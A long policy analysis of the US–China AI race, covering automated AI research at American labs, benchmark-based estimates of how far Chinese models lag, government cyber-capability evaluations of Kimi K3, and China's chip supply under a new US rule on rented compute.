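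The best available estimate is that each extra point in a model's score raises productivity by about 9 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. A rate of 15 percent would require a gain of about ninefold, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high.

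Their conclusion is less certain than those numbers make it look. If the first quantity were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would fall to 8 percent and Anthropic would already be past it. The 9 percent figure is also an average over more than a year in which AI became steadily more useful, so the latest models may well add more.

There are also reasons to expect any acceleration to stop. AI is best at improving things that a computer can check quickly, such as the low-level code that runs a model on chips. If that code already runs at half the hardware's maximum speed, it can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which lasts until the parts that AI can't improve limit overall progress. A spurt can open a gap between two countries, but the follower can close it once it has its own spurt.

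METR's later study of Anthropic found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 and attributed most of the speedup to AI. That doesn't settle whether the acceleration is self-sustaining either, because a company can move to a faster pace and then stay there. If the acceleration were self-sustaining, the pace would keep rising even after the company stopped adding chips and staff, but no leading company has stopped adding them.

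### Inside the American laboratories

The most detailed published measure of automation comes from Anthropic. In September 2026 the company announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the figure is based on Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution to use without human involvement. "Leads" is AL4, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, but none had reached AL5. In August about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

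Anthropic based its 26 percent figure on internal records such as Slack messages, and used AI systems to help rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk in having AI judge AI, and that the industry has no standard method. The trend is probably real, because inconsistent rating alone could not explain a rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months. But other companies' figures may not be comparable.

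The index measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would finish only 1.35 times as fast. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude produced so much code that the people reviewing it became the bottleneck.

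Outsiders have had to judge speed mainly from what employees report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's judgement about an earlier model, Opus 4.6, rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had already mastered most of the tests. The fourfold gain in productivity comes from another staff survey, in the document Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company didn't think AI had come close to doubling its overall pace. It estimated that doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed.

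Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace of progress takes a 40-fold gain. It guesses that making researchers five times as fast would be enough. Anthropic's estimate implies an exponent on labour of 0.19, while Redwood's implies 0.43, close to the 0.47 implied by the AI Futures Project's figure. The figures aren't quite comparable, since one researcher working five times as fast can do more than five researchers working side by side. Still, the range shows that the exponent, which matters most, is very uncertain. A true fourfold gain would speed up progress by 1.3 times on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times on Redwood's.

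Test scores can show whether progress has sped up without relying on anyone's impressions, but the result depends on the starting date. A blogger's *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that, by Anthropic's calculations in the spring, scores were rising 1.86 times as fast as before if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. The higher figure depended almost entirely on one new model, Mythos Preview. METR's autumn estimate, based on more models, is just under double the earlier rate, close to Anthropic's lower figure.

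A trend can also speed up for reasons other than automation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, long before AI could do much research. Epoch links that change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and to a new emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. Chinese developers adopted both methods. An acceleration that comes from new ideas can spread to a follower this way, but one that depends on 30,000 agents running on American chips can't.

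### Open-ended research

AI systems do best at research tasks with a clear score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that on CORE-Bench, where a model must reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its analysis, the success rate rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Original research has no known answer to check against, and someone has to decide which question is worth asking, what would count as evidence and when to give up.

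*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this using the research questions from two papers that scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. For each question, an agent built on Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, additional credit for experiments and full internet access. The scientists, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any submission.

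They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas were much like the scientists' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and then presented the weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction. They also left more than half of their credit unspent, even though the researchers had encouraged them to use it. A run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways.

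Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. Developers have since released stronger models, though Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

The follower benefits if AI models remain poor at choosing research directions. A lab with many chips could run many automated engineers, but people would still have to decide what to work on, and a small team with good judgement could remain competitive, as Kimi K3's admirers think Moonshot has. If the next models overcome this weakness, the leader can use its chips directly to do better research, and its rival's talented staff will matter much less.

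### What a widening lead would look like

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University brought together people from AI companies, government and universities to discuss where automated AI research might lead. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes four pictures the participants had in mind. Each has different consequences for the race between the US and China, although the participants didn't discuss them in those terms.

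In an explosion, AI does more and more of the research and each gain helps produce the next, so the leader's gap grows very quickly. In a fizzle, AI automates the research but runs into diminishing returns, so the leader plateaus and the follower has time to catch up. In what the report calls the Amdahl's law model, some tasks never become automatic, and progress goes only as fast as people can do them. In an "expanding pie", progress may be fast but keeps creating new kinds of work that only humans can do. In the last two cases, skilled researchers stay valuable and chips alone don't decide the outcome.

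Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle whether AI progress will explode or plateau, because each side can explain away awkward results. Someone who expects an explosion can blame an AI's failure at a task on poor software tools that developers will soon fix, while someone who expects a plateau can dismiss a success by saying the task was easy. Toner and colleagues are probably right about forecasts of superintelligence. It is easier to tell whether one country is pulling away from another, because that depends on the difference between two developers and not on the eventual limits of AI.

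| What to measure | The lead is compounding | The follower is keeping up |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to get from one level of capability to the next | The follower takes longer than the leader did, and the difference keeps growing | The follower takes no longer than the leader did |
| Leading American companies compared with each other | The one with the most research compute draws steadily ahead | They stay within a month or two of each other |
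| Research gained from each improvement in AI | It rises well past the threshold, and progress keeps accelerating | It levels off, or the leader slows down |
| Experiments needed to test a new idea | They have to grow along with frontier models | Small ones still show what will work at full scale |

The first row is the most direct test. It avoids the problem in the two-country example, where the lag fell for four months while the gap doubled. An analyst would pick several capability levels that the leader passed after automation began and measure how long each side took to get from one to the next. In the example, the leader takes four months to get from level 6 to level 18, and the follower takes eight.

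Comparing American companies could give an answer sooner, because they all have access to the best chips and differ mainly in how many they own and how well they use them. If more compute gives as large an advantage in automated research as the first view requires, the effect should appear among these companies before it appears between countries. It hadn't appeared by early 2026, but Claude was then leading less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research.

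Experiments that need little compute would help a follower with few chips, but they would also remove one of the main obstacles to an intelligence explosion, which the leader would probably reach first. The follower would trail by less time than it otherwise would, but the gap in capabilities could still be very large.

All these tests depend on knowing which models companies have. Toner and colleagues expect that, as automated research becomes more valuable, companies may keep their best models to themselves for longer. A Chinese developer could then match everything that OpenAI and Anthropic have released while falling further behind what they use internally. Outsiders would need to know when each company began using each model internally. They would also need something like Anthropic's index for Chinese laboratories, to show whether a laboratory with fewer chips gets the same help from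 AI once its models are equally capable.

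## How far behind Chinese models are

Published estimates from 2026 put Chinese models two to ten months behind American ones. They differ partly because testers tested different models in different months, but even for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone, estimates range from three to eight months.

Most of these estimates use roughly the same method. A tester gives many models the same tasks, combines each model's results into one score, and looks up when the leader first reached the follower's current score.

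### How CAISI got eight months

CAISI published one of the best-documented estimates in May 2026. It adapted item response theory, a method from exam design for working out how able each student is and how hard each question is. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty on the same scale, by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI reported V4 Pro's results on nine of the benchmarks.

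| Benchmark | Skill | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% |
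| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% |

On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. The difference of 460 points is 2.3 triplings, and 3^2.3 is about 12, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task are about 12 times V4 Pro's. (In later work CAISI described 400 points as a tenfold increase. By that rule the answer is 14, so the "3" is probably rounded.)

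GPT-5.5 has about a 58 percent chance of succeeding at a hard task where V4 Pro has a 10 percent chance, and about a 99 percent chance at an easy task where V4 Pro has a 90 percent chance.

The averages in the table look much closer than that because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Even on the cyber benchmark, GPT-5.5's odds of success are only about five times V4 Pro's. If half of a benchmark's tasks were like the hard one above and half like the easy one, V4 Pro would average 50 percent and GPT-5.5 about 79 percent, so GPT-5.5's odds would be less than four times as high. The single score also doesn't show that V4 Pro nearly matches GPT-5.5 in mathematics but is far behind in cyber.

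CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. American models gained roughly 460 points over those eight months, so the 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's score equals about two weeks of progress. Random error is too small to explain why other testers estimated a gap of four or five months, but a different choice of tests could explain it.

The gap in points depends much more on timing than the lag in months does. GPT-5.5 came out in the same week as V4 Pro. V4 Pro was only 199 points behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, which is a threefold difference in odds. The lag is eight months whichever of the two models V4 Pro is compared with.

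### The other estimates

DeepSeek's technical paper puts V4 three to six months behind the best models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). The technical paper compares V4 with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Opus 4.5 on reasoning and agentic tasks. CAISI reads DeepSeek's own benchmark results as showing a smaller gap, putting V4 level with models only two months old.

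The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested only cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the frontier even at release, so V4 Pro's lag on that test exceeded the four-to-seven-month range.

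On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch later compared open-weight models with closed ones and found that the best open models have been four months and eight points behind since January 2026. The leading open models in Epoch's 2026 data are Chinese, so this is close to a comparison between countries, though it leaves out China's closed models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* also reports a four-month gap, citing Mozilla. Epoch's most recent estimate, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only cyber and puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

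Some widely quoted figures measure the gap in benchmark scores rather than time. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, put the gap at 3 percent, the lowest yet. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* shows that this figure comes from one public benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and a model from Anthropic scored 83.4. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which also uses benchmark percentages, describes the gap as "effectively closed", according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026).

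The November scores from Artificial Analysis look very different. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a score of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is 28 percent lower.

| Source | Date | Chinese model | Compared with | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | April 2026 | V4 | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Opus 4.5 | Developer's own assessment | 3–6 months |
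| CAISI | May 2026 | V4 Pro | GPT-5 | Score across five domains | 8 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | Best open-weight models | Best closed models | Combined index | 4 months, 8 points |
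| Barry | August 2026 or later | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Stanford, in Tech Jack Solutions | 2026 | Leading models | Leading US models | Benchmark percentages | "Effectively closed" |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in Mint | October 2026 | V4.1 Flash | An Anthropic model | LiveBench | 81.1 against 83.4 |
| Artificial Analysis, in Ahmed | November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 | Combined index | 47 against 65 |

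Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University gave the shortest estimate of the lag, two to three months, in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). He didn't say how he measured it.

### Public and private tests

A developer can accidentally train a model on a public benchmark's questions, or on very similar ones, whereas private benchmarks keep their questions secret. Before GLM-5.2 came out, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese labs may be teaching to the test, possibly unwittingly.

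CAISI's results fit that pattern. V4 Pro did worst relative to GPT-5.5 on three benchmarks that DeepSeek hadn't reported. Two of them, PortBench and a version of ARC-AGI-2, use questions that aren't public.

Critics of CAISI can fairly object that outsiders can't check a secret test, and that this one was written by an agency of the leading country's government. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that Artificial Analysis shows a roughly steady gap while CAISI shows a widening one. CAISI replies that it fixed its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't choose them based on the results. It also ran V4 Pro on the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public benchmark to check its setup.

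That reply rules out picking benchmarks after seeing the scores, but the original list could still favour American models. CAISI also gives each of its five domains equal weight, although cyber and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each of the nine used for V4 Pro. Those two benchmarks, both among V4 Pro's worst, therefore count for as much as the five in natural sciences and mathematics combined. If every benchmark counted equally, mathematics would make up a third of the total and the lag would probably be shorter.

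Still, I think CAISI's estimate is more believable than the 3 percent figure. Tveit Ihle, who doesn't work for the American government, found about the same lag on private tests. The ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI, produces ARC-AGI-2.

The two charts may contradict each other less than The Decoder suggests. CAISI's scale measures odds, and a gap that stays constant in percentage points can widen in odds. The odds for a score of 60 percent are 1.5 times those for 50 percent, while the odds for 90 percent are 2.25 times those for 80 percent.

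### What the scores leave out

The percentage gap between two models shrinks when a test is too easy for both. Suppose one model's odds of success are 12 times another's on every task. If the weaker model succeeds on a task 95 percent of the time, the stronger one succeeds more than 99 percent of the time, so the two look nearly equal. This may affect LiveBench scores above 80 somewhat. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises against measuring every past model on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the time when it was made.

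Changing the tests makes it harder to compare results over time, though. In June, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored about 17 percent above GLM-5.2, the best Chinese model, on Artificial Analysis's benchmarks. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 38 percent above Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis changed its method between the two comparisons, so the figures can't be read as a trend.

Chinese models trail US models by more on long tasks than on short ones. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 81 and Opus 4.8 scored 85 on tests of work in a computer terminal, but on long programming projects they scored 13 and 26. A small difference in how often the models make mistakes could account for much of that. If a job has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 96 percent of the time finishes 13 percent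 of jobs, while one that gets each step right 97.3 percent of the time finishes about 25 percent.

Some rankings, such as Arena's, measure preference rather than success. People compare two models' outputs and vote for the one they like better. Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch, the first Chinese model to do so, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. China had no lag by that measure, but voters can reward an attractive web page without noticing that the code behind it is fragile.

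The choice of benchmarks matters even when every test is fair. Moonshot published 35 results for K3, on benchmarks it chose itself. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

Testers also limit how many tokens a model may use, and a model that reasons longer may run out before it finishes. CAISI allowed the equivalent of a million tokens for each cyber task, while UK AISI allowed five attempts of 2.5 million each. The difference in limits probably isn't the main reason their figures differ. When UK AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of tasks, each Chinese model still matched the same American ones.

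### From points to months

A small difference in score can change the estimated lag by months. GLM-5.1 came out on 7 April 2026 and scored 149.9 on Epoch's index, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 followed on 20 April with 151.6. GPT-5 was the first American model to reach GLM-5.1's level, eight months before it, and Gemini 3 Pro was the first to reach K2.6's level, five months before it. The lag is therefore three months shorter for K2.6, although the 1.7-point difference between the two Chinese models is well within the margin of error.

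This happens because the best American score on Epoch's index barely changed between August and November 2025 and then rose quickly. A Chinese model that scored just above the August–November level was only a few months behind American models, but many points below the best one. This also explains how a Chinese model can be four months and eight points behind, even though American developers took more than eight months to gain the eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

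Most of these estimates also describe a Chinese model on the day it came out, when its lag is smallest. The lag then grows by a month every month until the next Chinese release. If China's best model is four months behind at launch and its successor, also four months behind, comes out six months later, the lag averages seven months over that period and reaches ten just before the successor's release. Launch-day comparisons can go out of date quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third place to ninth in about two months, which The Korea Times attributes to new American models.

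Release dates also leave out the months when a company uses a model only internally. The lag between what the two sides actually have is

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

where each delay is the time between first serious internal use and release. If the measured lag is seven months, the American company waits four months and the Chinese company waits one, the true lag is ten months. If the Chinese company waits longer, the true lag is shorter than it looks. Nobody outside the companies knows these delays well.

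About seven months seems the best single estimate of how far Chinese models trail US models in general ability at release, though anything from five to nine would be reasonable. The lower end relies on public tests and the upper end on private ones. Whether the lag is growing or shrinking is harder to say. UK AISI found it shrinking on cyber up to mid-2026, but its comparison doesn't show whether Chinese models will match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that April.

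### Kimi K3 on cyber tasks

The first good evidence of how far behind Chinese models are came in July, when the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models in cyber capabilities, although it ranked third in the world for general ability at the time. Some of the figures below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

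| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit development, average score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Tasks on which the model reached the most serious outcome, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Simulated network attack, average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models completed it in six or seven. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows that K3 could attack a small, weakly protected system, but not whether it could attack a well-defended one. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work.

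The institutes did not give the lag in months, but their results set an upper limit on it for one test. GLM-5.2 had got about as far in the same simulated attack as Opus 4.5, and K3 got further. Opus 4.5 came out less than eight months before K3, so K3 was less than eight months behind on that test. Even so, K3 got little more than halfway through an attack that the leading models nearly finished.

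These results are preliminary. K3's overall cyber score comes from the exploit benchmark alone, which covers a single piece of software. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards, which is the right way to compare what the two countries' developers can build. Ordinary customers can't switch them off, so for them the gap between K3 and an American model is smaller than these results show.

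K3's weakness in cyber also shows that a general score can't replace a test of a particular skill. The Decoder suggests that K3 learned partly from Claude's answers, which would contain little offensive cyber work because Anthropic blocks such requests. This explanation is plausible, but the tests can't confirm it.

### Ability to do AI research

If automated research decides the race, the most important measure is how much a country's best internal model speeds up AI research there. Exam questions in mathematics and science, where the gap is smallest, are a poor measure of this. A better test would give both countries' models the same long research projects on unpublished questions, with equal compute for experiments, and have experts judge the results. Testers would then need to repeat it with each country's actual chip supply, because a good automated researcher is more useful to a company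 that can run many copies.

Nobody appears to have published even the first half of that comparison for the leading models of 2026. CAISI's five domains don't include AI research, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open-ended research questions, but all the agents were built on American models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) listed how to measure the American lead among its open research questions.

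The nearest substitutes are long tasks in which a model has to plan, write code and recover from its own mistakes. Chinese models do worse on these than their general rankings suggest. Examples include GLM-5.2's score on long programming projects, V4 Pro's score on PortBench (which involves rewriting a program in another language) and K3's progress in the simulated attack. None of these tasks requires a model to choose a research question or decide whether a result is real, so Chinese models could be either further behind or closer on AI research than these scores suggest.

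Kimi K3's weights are public, so a team could fairly cheaply test it on the questions that Kirgis and colleagues used, with the same software, budget and reviewers. The test would compare only released models, but it would provide the first direct evidence of how far behind Chinese models are in the ability that the AI Futures Project and Anthropic expect to decide the race.

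## How many chips, researchers and power stations China can bring to bear

Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind American developers despite having far fewer chips. How long they can keep that up depends partly on where their chips come from, because the United States can cut off some sources more easily than others.

### Four sources of chips

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips that Chinese companies could use, in H100 equivalents.

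| Source | Estimate | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million | 16% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

The figures for Chinese-made and legally imported chips are the most reliable, because chip companies report their sales. Nobody reports smuggling, so ChinaTalk gave each unknown a range of plausible values and ran 200,000 random combinations. One news story, about an alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, raised ChinaTalk's median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. A companion ChinaTalk article started from the compute that China's AI industry seems to need and also arrived at about 2.8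 million, but ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has since put China's total for 2026 at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. It estimates that renting supplies nearly a quarter of this and smuggling another fifth, according to Hindustan Times. Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips make up around a third of China's compute, and possibly most of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

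The rented chips matter more than their share of China's total compute suggests. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model that lowered the estimate of that share to about a fifth. But the rented chips made up a third of the compute China could use to train the most advanced models, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips do. That third was roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents, about as much as Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

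An H100 equivalent measures only how fast a chip does arithmetic. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export controls, and ChinaTalk counts them as 224,000 H100 equivalents. But the H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running trained models because of its high memory bandwidth, so totals in H100 equivalents understate China's capacity to serve users.

### Why the published ratios differ

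Estimates of the American advantage in compute run from about 2 to 1 up to 16 to 1.

| US to China | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 to 1 | Wu Hequan, a Chinese engineer | National shares of the world's computing capacity |
| 5 to 1 | AI Futures Project | Advanced AI chips in each country in 2024 |
| 7 to 1 | Dan Wang | "Compute capacity" in November 2026, with no method given |
| 11 to 1 | A study cited by Anthropic | Compute each side could use if Washington tightened its controls |
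| 16 to 1 | Institute for Progress | Compute for training AI |

Wu told a conference that the United States had 46 percent of global computing capacity and China had 21 percent, according to Global Times' *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026). He seems to have counted computing in general, which would include many machines of little use for frontier AI.

The AI Futures Project counts chips by country to get its 5 to 1 ratio, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count for neither side. Wang's 7 to 1 ratio is harder to interpret, but it can be roughly checked against ChinaTalk's April count, which gives China 2.8 million of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents. If American companies could use all of the remaining 17 million or so, they would have had about six times as much computing power as China.

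The 11 to 1 ratio that Anthropic cites is a projection that assumes the US government acts. The 16 to 1 ratio describes the present but covers only training, to which China's H20 chips contribute little. Because the ratios measure different things, they don't show a trend. The American advantage has probably grown since 2024, but nobody has shown that it tripled.

### Losing the rented and smuggled chips

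If the United States has seven times China's compute, and China loses the quarter it rents and the fifth it smuggles, China would keep 55 percent of its compute. The United States would then have about 13 times as much compute as China (7 ÷ 0.55).

| What China loses | Compute it keeps | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 7 to 1 |
| Smuggled chips | 80% | 8.8 to 1 |
| Rented chips | 75% | 9.3 to 1 |
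| Both | 55% | 12.7 to 1 |

ChinaTalk's April figures give nearly the same result. Excluding rented and smuggled chips, China had 1.36 million H100 equivalents, while the rest of the world had about 17 million, or 12.6 times as many.

Washington can't produce this result quickly. Smuggled chips are already in Chinese data centres, and better policing only stops more from arriving. Restrictions mainly slow the growth of China's compute. Before the new American rule, the Institute for Progress expected that compute to grow from 4.6 million H100 equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. Rented compute accounted for 1.8 million of the increase, growing from 1 million to 2.8 million. If China lost every rented chip and the rest of the forecast held, it would still have 6 million in 2027, about 30 percent more than its 2026 total.

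Even if China lost the full 45 percent of its chips, its research would still run at 74 percent of its former pace, assuming Gan's exponent of ½ on compute.

### The American rule on rented compute

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if they know it gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure American export rules use for a chip's speed. About 750 H100s reach that limit, far too few to train a frontier model.

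The rule counts linked data centres together, so customers can't avoid the limit by spreading their work over several small sites. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it also covers middlemen who train or provide models for Chinese companies. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the supplier has to assume they are restricted. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future shipments. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, whoever the customer is, though American-owned buyers can report their shipments instead.

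Enforcement should be easier because the known sites are concentrated. ChinaTalk found that three data centres in Johor, in southern Malaysia, hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

But the rule exempts chips used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video on TikTok. A company that ChinaTalk believes to be ByteDance, TikTok's original owner, provides 69 percent of the revenue of the firm that runs the two largest Johor sites. If officials accept that its chips are used only to recommend videos, the rule could exempt much of the rented supply. Chinese companies can also still rent chips inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects the US government to address that.

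The bureau's legal authority is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise companies that renting out computing capacity fell outside its regulations. The bureau had also supported a bill to let it regulate such rentals, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

ChinaTalk's model measures how much the rule delays China's large clusters in reaching a given amount of compute. Every 10 percent of China's rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028. The rule would therefore have to stop somewhat more than half of that rented compute to produce the six months in the article's title. ChinaTalk adds that this is a delay in compute, not capability, because Chinese developers can still copy methods, distil American models or steal their weights. The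 US lead in AI would probably grow by less than six months.

### The first effects

The companies' reactions suggest that rented chips were important to them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late, Hindustan Times reports. Tencent had already lost a large supply in early November, when Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned that the company's shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years, and said it would train more of its Qwen models on its own chips. Ahmed, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai has delayed releases because it lacks chips.

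These are early reports, and executives have reasons to blame Washington for delays. Alibaba and Tencent have profits from other businesses and large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai don't make a profit and depend on new models to attract investment. The rule may therefore do most damage to these four, which have produced many of China's best models. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to a White House statement that Ryan Fedasiuk cites in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. This supports Dylan Patel's point about rented chips.

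Companies that mainly use AI have noticed the rule much less. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology firm, says in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that few such companies train their own models, and those that do don't need the best chips. The rule may therefore widen the American lead at the frontier without slowing adoption in China much at first.

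### The H200s that Beijing turned away

China could have legally acquired more chips in 2026. In January, the US government agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200, which the Institute for Progress rates as almost six times as powerful as the H20. The institute estimated that Chinese labs could build supercomputers with H200s that roughly matched the best American ones, but would spend about 50 percent more. The think tank IAPS calculated that 280,000 H200s would let DeepSeek match xAI's largest data centre as it stood in March.

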